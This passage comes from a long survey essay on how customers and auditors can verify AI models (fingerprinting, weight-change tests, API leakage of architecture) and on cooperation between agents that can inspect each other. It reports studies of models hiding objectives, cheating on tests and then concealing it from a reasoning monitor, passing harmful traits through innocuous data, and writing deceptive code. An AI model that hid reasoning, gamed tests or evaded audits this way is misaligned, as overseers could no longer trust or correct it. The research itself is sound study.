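where n is how often the model gave that answer, N is the number of answers on record for it, and V is the number of different answers that all the models gave, plus one. The 0.1 prevents an answer that a model has never given from counting as impossible. Suppose N is 6 and V is 20. A model that said "petrichor" five times gets a probability of 5.1/8, or 64 per cent, and one that never said it gets 1.25 per cent. Hearing "petrichor" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first model by 51, far more than any single repayment could tell the lender about her borrower. Parikh multiplied these probabilities across all the answers and chose the model with the highest total.

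| One-word answers | Exact model identified | Family identified |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100% |

Random guessing would identify the exact model 1.1 per cent of the time. In a small blinded test on a second provider, the method identified all ten models with nearly all the questions, and eight of the ten with the best twenty.

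A customer who only needs to check a claim about which model is being served has an easier problem. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages for random choices, such as a number between 1 and 100. Each model's answers were skewed in a distinctive way. When the test's threshold was set so that it rejected genuine models and accepted impostors at the same rate, that rate was 7.3 per cent. The same answers were less reliable for identifying a model's family, which they did correctly 59.5 per cent of the time, compared with 18.4 per cent by chance.

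### Small changes and hidden instructions

A provider may also alter the right model, for instance by storing its weights less precisely to save money. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, looked for such changes by comparing replies from an API with replies from the original weights. They counted the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, and calculated

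distance = similarity within the API's replies + similarity within the original's replies − 2 × similarity between the two sets.

If the two sources are the same, the distance should be close to zero. If replies from the same source match at 12 positions on average, but replies from different sources match at only 10, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 10) = 4. The test then estimates how often chance alone would produce a distance that large. With ten samples for each of about 25 prompts, it detected a typical alteration 77.4 per cent of the time. Applied to 31 commercial versions of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, it detected differences from Meta's released weights in 11.

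Parikh's $7.20 audit in October 2026 seems much more reassuring, but it tested only which model each endpoint (a particular provider's copy of a model) most resembled, and a slightly altered Llama still resembles Llama more than any other model. Of the 96 endpoints, 92 matched the model they were advertised as. One of the four exceptions, sold as Llama 4 Maverick, was plainly a different model. It answered like Gemma 4, gave its name as Gemma 4 and charged for the number of tokens that Gemma 4 would use. Another matched the advertised model with its reasoning mode turned off, and the other two remained unexplained.

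One result from Gao and colleagues bears on whether an agent's owner can change its behaviour unnoticed. They trained a Llama model a little further on computer code, and their test detected the change more than half the time from the model's continuations of Wikipedia paragraphs. Undetectable changes are possible in theory, but ordinary training on one task tends to change a neural network's outputs slightly on all the others. This gives the customer some protection. However, the researchers were not trying to hide the change, and the test shows only that the model has changed, not whether it has become treacherous.

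Identification is harder when a model has been through more training or when someone is trying to defeat the test. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) reran LLMmap on 22 derived models, LLMmap ranked the correct parent first for only five. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) describes a test based on token counts that was perfect during development. On new cases, it gave a usable measurement for only half, and among those it recognised only half of the related pairs. A dishonest provider could also recognise a published set of test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Bruckner proposes continually rewording everyday questions, so that a provider would have to imitate the real model everywhere to be sure of avoiding detection. However, *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) cites work in which Cai and colleagues concluded that software tests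 alone are unreliable against subtle substitutions.

An identity test, like an attestation of the weights, does not reveal the instructions a model is following. A generic system prompt lowered Parikh's accuracy by 6 to 9 percentage points, and one that gave the model a new name and personality lowered it by 9 to 16. Such instructions can be long. When Parikh sent Grok 4.7 a one-line question, he was billed for 1,247 input tokens, compared with 12 for GPT-4o. Most of the difference was a fixed text that he could not read, and either the developer or the marketplace he used could have added it.

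### How much of the source code leaks out

In 2024 two groups independently used geometry to find that a language model's outputs reveal a little about its source code, the weights. At each step, a model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, where h is its internal width, and its last layer turns these into a score for every token in its vocabulary.

If a model has a width of two and a vocabulary of three words, each set of scores it outputs is a point in three-dimensional space. All the points lie on one plane, because the model computes each set of scores from only two numbers. Anyone who plots enough points can see the plane and conclude that the width is two. The same reasoning applies to real models, which have widths of several thousand and vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens. If the width is h, then once an observer has collected h linearly independent outputs, every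 further output is a linear combination of them. The observer can therefore find h by counting how many linearly independent outputs the model produces.

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to show that OpenAI's ada and babbage models had widths of 1,024 and 2,048. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the whole last layer of each for under $20. They also found the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096.

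Carlini and colleagues did not recover the earlier layers, which do most of the computation, and saw no obvious way to do so because those layers are not linear. They recovered even the last layer only up to a transformation, much as one might recover a map without knowing which way is north. The last layer alone does not determine a model's outputs, so someone who has it knows almost nothing about the policy beyond what the outputs had already shown.

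OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to make the method harder or more expensive. Many APIs now give at most the probability of the token the model chose. Ellis, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access*, showed that this still reveals something about a model's architecture, especially when combined with the time the model takes to begin its reply. On 32 open models, their estimates of width were off by 23 per cent on average. For models with more than three billion parameters, their estimates of the number of layers and of parameters were off by about 53 per cent. Their method needs over 200 billion tokens for a model with billions of parameters, which would cost over $200,000 at $1 per million tokens. Chen and Gong (2026), in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, recovered the output layer of a small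 pretrained model, again up to a transformation, from the choice of tokens alone.

The geometry of a model's outputs may be more useful for proving which model produced them than for exposing its code. Most models rescale their internal numbers to a fixed length before the last layer, so their outputs lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that is different for each model. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), this ellipse distinguished a model even from an earlier checkpoint of itself. Somebody who knows the ellipse can easily check an output against it. Working out the ellipse from outputs is much harder, because the known methods take time proportional to the sixth power of the model's width, so doubling the width multiplies the work by 64. The check needs the probabilities of many tokens, which few customers can now obtain.

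### Preferences hidden in numbers

Outputs can also carry traits that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues named this effect in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Their basic experiment has five steps:

1. Take a language model and instruct it to love owls. This is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue sequences of random numbers.
3. Delete every reply that contains anything except numbers and punctuation.
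4. Train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining sequences. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano named the owl in 12 per cent of its answers before training and in more than 60 per cent afterwards. Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student in this way. One teacher had picked up harmful tendencies from training on insecure computer code, and its student, which had also trained only on numbers, gave seriously harmful answers to almost 10 per cent of open-ended questions.

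Cloud and colleagues explain the effect by the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The teacher's preference for owls slightly changes how it computes everything, including numbers. Learning to produce the same numbers moves the student's weights in a similar direction, so the student acquires the preference too. Their experiments supported this explanation, because the preference generally failed to pass between different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which began from the same initial weights.

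Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the size of the subliminal learning effect varies greatly. When students based on the open model Qwen2.5-7B were trained and tested under Qwen's standard system prompt, training on numbers raised their preference for wolves from 8.9 to 50.4 per cent in the best of eight settings. When the same students were tested without that prompt, the figure was only about 13 per cent. With a system prompt calling the model ChatGPT in both training and testing, it reached 97.9 per cent. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small addition to the weights.

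Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) dispute that last finding in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, because they observed the effect after training all the weights of the small model Pythia-160M. They also tested how closely related the teacher and student had to be. For each pairing, they trained many students under different settings, along with control students whose teacher lacked the preference. They then counted the runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than any control was.

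| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, a different architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

A shared starting point makes a great difference, but it isn't strictly necessary. The medians exclude runs that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical gain between unrelated models. But one student with different starting weights and a different data order gained 61 points, so it isn't safe to assume that unrelated models are always immune. All of these models are tiny by 2026 standards.

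People can't detect the teacher's preference for owls by reading the number sequences, and neither could the language models that Cloud and colleagues asked to inspect them. Most of the signal lies at a few positions where teachers with different preferences would have chosen different tokens. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers in the replies destroys the signal, so it can't be a code in which particular numbers stand for owls. Tang and colleagues found an exception when they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their frequencies. Pythia students still acquired between 40 and 92 per cent of the original preference. A statistician could notice that some of those numbers were too common, but would have no reason to connect them with an animal.

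The data still contains information that the right tools can recover. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from its number sequences by automatically searching for a prompt. An auditor with the same base model could also train a copy on suspect data and question the copy, but she would have to think to ask about the right trait. Training a close relative of a model on its outputs can therefore reveal a disposition even when the outputs look harmless to every human reader. Those readers could not confirm that data from an untrusted model was safe to train on.

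### Searching for a hidden objective

Unlike the student in the owl experiment, which is not looking for a preference, an auditor has to search for an objective without knowing what it is. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic staged such a search as a game. They trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, by exploiting their flaws. They described the flaws to the model in invented documents, for example that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. The model learned to exploit flaws that it had only read about, and they then trained it not to admit what it was doing.

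Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams that had its weights and training data discovered the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, did not discover it.

This suggests that seeing inside an agent is useful, but the fourth team lacked both the weights and the data, and it was only one team, so the result cannot show which kind of access mattered. The training data was also unusually helpful, because some of it described the flaws that the model was exploiting. A developer whose model had acquired a bad objective by accident would have no such documents.

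This model showed its quirks in response to ordinary requests, such as one for a recipe, whereas with a combination lock the betrayal occurs on one input in a million. The difficulty here was in explaining the quirks, because chocolate in a recipe has many possible explanations and an auditor has to find the one that also accounts for odd habits in poetry and programming. The fourth team could observe as much of the policy as it had time for, but it still had to infer the goal behind it.

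Later work suggests that auditors can do better from outside than the fourth team did. In *AuditBench*, Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret political loyalties, which the models did not admit to when asked. An AI agent then audited them with different sets of tools, and did best with black-box tools that used other models to generate varied prompts. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped, but the agent often failed to make good use of the evidence they produced. Behaviours were much easier to find when a model had learned them from documents than from demonstrations. Every model in the study had a hidden behaviour, but an auditor of a real system would not know whether there was one to find, and so whether to keep looking.

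Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that models may act differently when they recognise a test.

### Asking the model to predict itself

An agent might know things about its own policy that nobody could learn from its past behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) tested this by asking a model how it would behave in hypothetical situations, such as whether its reply to a certain prompt would begin with a vowel. The researchers trained one model to predict its own replies and a second to predict the first model's replies from the same examples. If the examples contained everything there was to know about the first model's behaviour, the two should have done equally well, but the first model did better. When further training changed the first model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. It had an advantage only on simple tasks, and not on more complex ones such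 as predicting features of a long story.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation for why a model might predict its own replies better than a different model does. Models that differ in training or design may also differ in how easily they learn to predict a given set of replies, so a model might predict itself best without any access to its own inner workings. A fairer comparison would use a second model almost identical to the first. The paper compared many open models on questions of grammar and word prediction, and found that a model's statements about language matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of a closely similar model.

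In *Emergent Introspection in AI Is Content-Agnostic*, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald (2026) studied a more direct kind of self-knowledge by altering the internal activity of open models and testing whether the models could detect the change. The models could sometimes detect that something unusual had happened, but could not reliably identify what it was. Self-reports this unreliable would be of little use to a lender. She would also need the model to report honestly, which the models in the auditing experiments had learned not to do.

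### Reading the reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If that text is part of the computation that leads to the choice, reading it reveals part of the decision procedure. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI studied a model that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by tricking the tests instead of solving the problem. A second model that saw only the first one's actions caught about 60 per cent of the cheating. When it could also read the reasoning, it caught about 95 per cent, because the cheating model often wrote down its plans.

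Training can easily weaken this evidence. When Baker and colleagues penalised the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. The penalty changed the text that the monitor read more than it changed the model's policy. Reasoning is therefore better evidence of a policy if nobody has trained the model to make it look good.

A model's written reasoning can also leave out what determined its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. In cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

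The two results are compatible. A model can follow a hint in a multiple-choice question without working anything out, but it may be unable to plan complicated cheating without writing the steps down. Scott Emmons and colleagues (2025) made this argument in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. On their account, a model's written reasoning is most informative about plans that the model could not carry out without it. This helps observers while models are weak, but more capable models can do more without writing it down. In September 2026, OpenAI stated that the reasoning of its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had become harder to monitor.

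## Experiments with software agents that can inspect each other

A short program has to contain the instructions that produce its move, whereas a language model can leave its real reasons out of its written reasoning. Barasz and colleagues proved that programs able to read each other's instructions can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. But a person has to write such programs or a learning algorithm has to find them, and mutual defection remains an equilibrium even when the programs can read each other's instructions in full. Several experiments have examined which strategies people, learning algorithms and language models come up with themselves.

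### A tournament between readable programs

In *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013), Alex Mennen reported on a LessWrong contest in which each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Each of the 21 entries played every other entry once. Mutual defection earned each program one point, so a program whose 20 games all ended that way would have scored 20 points.

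Margaret Sy won with 39 points. Her program ignored its opponent's code and defected at random about 80 per cent of the time. The programs in second and third place also ignored their opponents' code and in effect tossed a coin.

Luck played a large part in this. Three entries did nothing but cooperate, yet they scored 24, 26 and 28. One participant reran the whole tournament 100 times to average out the luck, and the order changed:

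| Entrant | How the program played | Original score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn | Cooperated only with the three unconditional cooperators | 33 | 37.08 |
| selbram | Defected in every original game | 34 | 36.15 |
| Margaret Sy | Chose at random, usually defecting | 39 | 34.95 |
| THE BLACK KNIGHT | Tossed a coin | 36 | 32.48 |
| rpglover64 | Tossed a coin | 38 | 32.03 |
| Three entrants | Always cooperated | 24 to 28 | About 26.1 |

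Quinn's program, which had the best average, was built to pass other programs' tests for cooperation. The contest rules included a sample program that simulated its opponent playing an unconditional cooperator and cooperated if the opponent did. Because Quinn expected other entrants to use similar tests, Quinn's program cooperated with unconditional cooperators and defected against everyone else. This would not have worked against Oesterheld's simulating program, which tests opponents on the real input.

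Quinn's program also waited nine seconds before defecting, so an opponent that ran it twice would exceed the time limit and score zero points instead of one. The delay did not improve Quinn's own score and made sense only because the entrants were competing for rank.

The second-place program, by selbram, was meant to cooperate with opponents that simulated it properly, but hardly any did. A participant studied the programs that had cooperated with it and found that all but two would also have cooperated with a program that always defects, so most of those it exploited lacked even a basic check.

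Simulation also works badly against opponents that choose at random, because they may cooperate in the simulation and then defect in the real game. Other entrants had trouble with the programming. One adapted the idea behind PrudentBot, but the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code. Another submitted an unconditional cooperator and explained that they didn't know Scheme, the contest's programming language, well enough to write anything more complicated.

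The tournament is thus weak evidence about what readable programs can achieve. It shows that a cooperative program needs enough suitable partners, and that people writing programs independently may not produce them. A second LessWrong tournament, in 2014, had more cooperation. Its programs could simulate each other and played matches of 100 rounds. The two joint winners checked whether an opponent would punish defection, and the high scorers nearly always cooperated with one another. However, repeated play allows retaliation, so the cooperation can't be attributed entirely to the programs' ability to inspect each other.

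### Learners that predict each other

An entrant to a tournament has to guess who else will enter, but a learning algorithm can adjust its policy after each game based on its payoff. Hutter's *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020) paired two learners that repeatedly played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, changing their policies between games. Each could predict how the other would play against it. Like Oesterheld's simulating program, each had to decide without a prediction some of the time, here at least one time in a thousand.

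Four probabilities made up a learner's policy:

- how often it predicted its opponent before choosing
- how often it cooperated when it made no prediction
- how often it cooperated after predicting cooperation
- how often it cooperated after predicting defection

Oesterheld's program is one setting of these numbers, so the learners could have found a policy that sustains cooperation.

Ordinary learners changed their policies in whichever direction would raise their own payoff if the opponent stayed the same, and they always ended in mutual defection. When Hutter started them close to Oesterheld's program, they cooperated at first, but cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps.

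The decline began because a learner whose partner nearly always reciprocates does slightly better by cooperating unconditionally than by reciprocating, since it avoids answering an occasional defection with another. But once it cooperates unconditionally, its partner has no reason to keep rewarding cooperation and can profit by defecting.

Hutter then used learners that take the opponent's learning into account. An ordinary learner A tries to increase its payoff V_A(θ_A, θ_B), where θ_A and θ_B are the two policies. The opponent-aware method known as LOLA instead tries to increase

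V_A(θ_A, θ_B + η × ∂V_B/∂θ_B).

The added term is the change A expects B to make next, and η is the step size A expects. Since B's next step depends on A's policy, A can also choose a policy that leads B to change in A's favour. A learner drifting towards unconditional cooperation can predict that its partner will start to defect, and so stop drifting.

This was enough to produce cooperation. The reward was 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection, and pairs of LOLA learners averaged about 29 after 1,000 steps. Cooperation was almost certain when η was about three times the size of the opponent's real steps. When η was very small, the learners behaved like ordinary learners and defected, and when it was very large, they cooperated less reliably.

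Foresight had worse results in Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to swerve or go straight. Each gets 30 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 40. If neither swerves, each loses 30. When one driver is visibly committed to going straight, the other does best to swerve, and Hutter's learners discovered this. A LOLA learner with η set to 3 averaged 33 against one with η set to 1, which got less than 10. When both used 3, they averaged about 21, well below the 30 each would have got if both had swerved. With a simplified version of the calculation and a large η, both could learn to go straight, each predicting that the other would swerve.

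The learners had the same insight into each other in both games, but they used it to reward cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and to coerce each other in Chicken. They also had a lot of help. Hutter built in the ability to predict the opponent, and a LOLA learner needs to know the opponent's payoffs and current policy to calculate its next step.

### When agents know only how similar they are

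Real agents will rarely know this much about each other. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked whether a single number could be enough for agents to cooperate. In their model, two people each submit a policy, and before choosing a move, each policy receives a number that roughly measures how different the other policy is from it. A trusted mediator might supply this number, or the agents might be able to tell that they come from the same code base.

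In their Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player G dollars and defecting gives oneself one dollar. When G is 2, these are the familiar payoffs of $3, $2, $1 and $0. In the simplest case, each player submits only a threshold, θ, and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than θ. The observed difference is

|θ₁ − θ₂| + Z,

where Z is random noise, drawn separately for each player.

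Suppose that Z is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that Anna and Ben both choose a threshold of 1. The thresholds are identical, so neither observes a difference greater than 1, and both always cooperate. Now let Anna try to gain by lowering her threshold by a small amount x:

1. The thresholds differ by x, so each player observes a difference of x plus noise.
2. Anna cooperates only if her noise is at most 1 − 2x. She therefore defects with probability 2x, which earns her 2x dollars on average.
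3. Ben cooperates only if his noise is at most 1 − x. He defects with probability x, which costs Anna Gx dollars on average.

If Anna lowers her threshold by x, she gains 2x dollars and loses Gx dollars, so she profits only if G is less than 2. If G is 3 and she lowers it by 0.1, she gains 20 cents and loses 30. She loses the 30 cents because becoming more treacherous also makes her less like Ben, and Ben reacts to the difference.

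More generally, if the noise is uniform between 0 and ε and G is at least 2, there are two kinds of equilibrium. Either both thresholds are zero or less and the players always defect, or the thresholds are equal, above zero and at most ε. In many equilibria of the second kind, the players cooperate only some of the time. For example, two players with thresholds of 0.5 in Anna and Ben's game would each cooperate half the time.

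Cooperation also depends on the shape of the noise. If the noise follows a bell curve and G is 2, the players' common threshold can't be higher than the value at which the curve peaks, so even in the most cooperative equilibrium each player cooperates only half the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that full transparency can. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the proof allows a measure that is 0 for two chosen policies and 1 for everything else, which is much like the exact-copy program. A second, more useful theorem covers symmetric games in which each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, as in this Prisoner's Dilemma. If the measure treats both players alike, is lowest for copies and meets one further condition, the best equilibrium gives them equal payoffs, because a player who was earning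 less could submit a copy of the other's policy. This guarantee doesn't extend to programs that read each other's full code, which can still settle on unequal payoffs.

### Training networks to recognise their own kind

Anna and Ben each had to choose only one number. Oesterheld and colleagues used more complicated actions to test whether neural networks could learn similar behaviour. Each network had to produce a whole mathematical function, which counted as more cooperative the closer it was to a target function. A second target represented defection. Mutual cooperation was worth −1 to each player and mutual defection −5.

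The networks took turns improving their policies against each other. This training alone led to mutual defection, because a network does best to defect unless its opponent already cooperates with similar policies, and it is very unlikely to reach the cooperative function by chance.

Oesterheld and colleagues therefore trained each network separately beforehand. They rewarded it for doing well against an exact copy of itself and against a randomly generated network. This taught it to cooperate when the reported difference was small and to move towards defection as the difference grew.

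| | Runs | Runs ending in partial cooperation | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With the preliminary training** | 28 | 26 | −2.77 |
| **Without it** | 26 | 0 | −5.26 |

An average of −2.77 is a little over halfway from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The networks cooperated almost fully after preliminary training, but became less cooperative as they trained against each other. Training against random networks also prepares them poorly for a skilled opponent. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that their method sometimes produces networks that cooperate with opponents too unlike themselves.

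The networks could rely on the number they received, but a mimic would try to falsify it. The programs behind Duclaux and colleagues' transparency thresholds could likewise rely on their signals.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) applies the idea of similarity to language models but defines equilibrium differently. Each agent believes that if it changes its strategy, the other will make the same change with probability b. Suppose both are cooperating for the usual dollar payoffs. An agent that switches to defection expects $1 with probability b and $3 otherwise, or 3 − 2b dollars on average. Cooperation is therefore stable if b is at least one half. When b is 0, the definition reduces to ordinary Nash equilibrium, and when b is 1, the agents are like the psychological twins.

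The 2026 model relies on substantially different reasoning. Anna's lower threshold changed the number that Ben saw, whereas in the 2026 model an agent's own change of mind is only evidence about the other agent, and a causal decision theorist would ignore that evidence. Exact similarity is also rare in practice, because two language-model agents would need the same underlying model, stored at the same precision, with the same surrounding software and instructions.

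### Language models that write and read strategies

Language models can write programs and read other people's, so they can replace the tournament's human entrants. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested how well models understand the programs they read. They took 239 programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. They repeated the test without comments and class names, and then with every name in the code scrambled, so that a model couldn't recognise tit-for-tat by its name.

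| Model | Original code | No comments or class names | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering at once | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The best models clearly followed the logic of the code, though even o4-mini was wrong about roughly one program in eight. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. The question was also fairly easy, because it concerned behaviour towards a harmless opponent, so a program like Quinn's would have counted as cooperative.

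Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. They gave each agent one of three goals: simply to maximise its score; to maximise it as cooperatively as possible, without deceiving or harming the opponent; or to maximise it and mislead the opponent where that helped.

The agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins and each can hurt the other by taking coins of the other's colour. An agent first described a strategy in words, then turned it into a Python program that played ten rounds. The programs could read each other's current code during the game, and an agent could read the opponent's previous program and the history of play before writing its next one. The agents wrote ten programs in succession, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

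All three kinds of agent generally earned most when paired with a cooperative one. The other two kinds exploited cooperative agents, but only moderately. In the Coin Game, the agents that simply maximised their score did best, while results in the Prisoner's Dilemma depended on the pairing.

The deceptive agents' instructions suggested hiding a deception from anyone who read the code. These agents made the most attempts at exploitation, and they were the only ones that often wrote code that seemed designed mainly to mislead. Another model, GPT-4o, made these classifications after seeing both the programs and the agents' private descriptions of them. The deceptive agents still did not do much better than their opponents.

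A likely reason is that their opponents soon stopped relying on the code. Programs inspected each other most in the first of the ten versions and much less afterwards. The agents still adapted to each other between games, and the programs responded to what had happened in earlier rounds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, many settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, and misleading code can't fool a program that only copies its opponent's last move.

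That also limits what the experiment shows about transparency. Tit-for-tat works between agents that can't see each other's code, so much of the cooperation may have come from repetition. A single-round version would be a better test of whether language models can find the program equilibria that theorists have described. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner summarise Hutter's study as failing to reach cooperation, but only the ordinary learners failed to cooperate.

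To estimate which goals would last, they calculated how a population containing all three types would change if successful types became more common. If x is a type's share of the population, its rate of change is

x × (the type's average payoff − the population's average payoff).

In the Coin Game, the agents that maximised their score displaced the other two kinds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive agents were each stable. Cooperation could therefore survive once it was common, much as in Gauthier's model, but it was not certain to spread.

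Newer models have since superseded all those in the study. They would probably read strategies more accurately but might also write deceptions that are harder to spot, so the balance between honest and deceptive agents could shift either way.

### A car that everyone knows is careful

Ordinary learners failed to cooperate in both Hutter's experiment and that of Oesterheld and colleagues. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) identifies a more general reason for such failures and illustrates it with a self-driving car.

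Suppose a company wants its cars to arrive quickly and avoid collisions. It has a car choose at random each day between a careful and a more aggressive driving style. Other drivers don't know which style the car is using, so they treat it the same either way. The company finds that careful driving prevents many accidents and adds little time to trips, so it makes all its cars drive carefully.

Once the self-driving cars are common, other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks, and begin to cut in front of them and refuse them right of way. Journeys take much longer than the trial suggested, and some of the safety benefit disappears. Bell and colleagues cite reports of real drivers taking advantage of cautious self-driving cars.

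The trial measured the effect of careful actions but not the effect of a careful policy. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, what happens next depends on the current situation and the action. In what Bell and colleagues call a Newcomblike decision process, what happens next can also depend directly on the agent's policy, including how likely the agent is to take actions that it does not take.

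They give a numerical version of Newcomb's problem that can model a simple form of the car's situation. The car either holds its place, with probability p, or yields. Other drivers know p. Holding is worth 10p on average and yielding is worth 10p + 5, so the policy as a whole is worth 5 + 5p.

| How often the car holds its place | Value of holding | Value of yielding | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
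| Always | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Half the time | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Never | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Yielding is worth 5 more than holding in every row, but the car that never yields does best because others respect it. A standard learner estimates each action's value from experience and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. It therefore learns to yield, and its reward falls to 5 from as much as 10.

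Decision theorists call a policy ratifiable if every action it takes is the best available, given that the agent is following that policy. Bell and colleagues considered a learner that keeps trying every action, increasingly favours the best one, and has estimates that become accurate. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy. For the car, the only ratifiable policy is to always yield. A learner that stopped experimenting might settle on holding its place, but only because it had not learned what yielding would earn.

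Some common learners never settle on a policy in a problem called Death in Damascus, where Death predicts which of two cities a traveller will go to and waits there. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city with probability one half. These learners can't settle on that mixture because they nearly always take whichever action currently looks better.

Standard learners do not always fail when their policy is predictable. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who knows their policy, some learners find the best strategy, which is to play each move equally often. Bell and colleagues expect most real environments to depend only partly on an agent's policy. Their theorems cover fairly simple learners that estimate the value of actions, so they do not show how every modern training method will behave.

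Much like these learners, the two unreliable people Soares described will not learn what a different reputation would be worth by comparing one act with another.

A learner could avoid the problem by estimating the value of whole policies, though Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical that would be. The car company would have to use one driving style long enough for other drivers to learn what to expect before comparing it with another.

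## Evidence from outside the laboratory

Players in most experiments on conversation and trust could win only a few dollars, so they had little to gain by deceiving each other. On the British television show *Golden Balls*, two finalists who were strangers talked and then played a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma for an average jackpot of £13,416. In *Split or Steal?*, van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler (2012) analysed the choices of 574 finalists in 287 of the 288 episodes broadcast between 2007 and 2009.

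### Splitting or stealing a jackpot

Four contestants start each episode, and one is voted out in each of the first two rounds. The last two contestants discuss what they will do, then each secretly chooses "split" or "steal". If both split, they share the jackpot equally. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

Stealing never earns less than splitting, and it earns twice as much when the other player splits. Unlike in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, a player gets nothing if the other player steals, whether she splits or steals herself. If she expects the other player to steal, she can therefore split at no cost, perhaps to look generous on television.

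Of the 574 finalists, 52.8 per cent split. The rate was 73.4 per cent for jackpots of up to £500 and fell to about 45 per cent for larger ones, with no clear further decline above £1,500. A few hundred pounds is a lot of money in a laboratory, but van den Assem and colleagues suggest it looked like "peanuts" beside the sums mentioned earlier in the show. In the early episodes, when contestants had seen little of the programme, doubling the largest jackpot they could have won raised the chance of splitting by more than 12 percentage points. To predict a finalist's choice, an observer therefore needed to know both how much money was at stake and what the finalist was comparing it with.

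The estimates in the next table come from a statistical model that includes the finalists' promises. They apply to a 20-year-old white woman without higher education playing for the median jackpot of £4,300, and the effects may be larger or smaller for other people.

| Difference in the finalist or the situation | Change in the chance that the finalist splits |
|---|---|
| She explicitly promises to split | +31 points |
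| Her opponent explicitly promises to split | −8 points |
| Her opponent voted against her earlier | −24 points |
| She has higher education | +9 points |
| The jackpot is twice as large | −4 points |
| The finalist is a man of the same age | −29 points |

The difference between men and women shrank with age and then reversed. From the age of 46, men were significantly more likely than women to split. The estimate for earlier votes is based on only 28 finalists.

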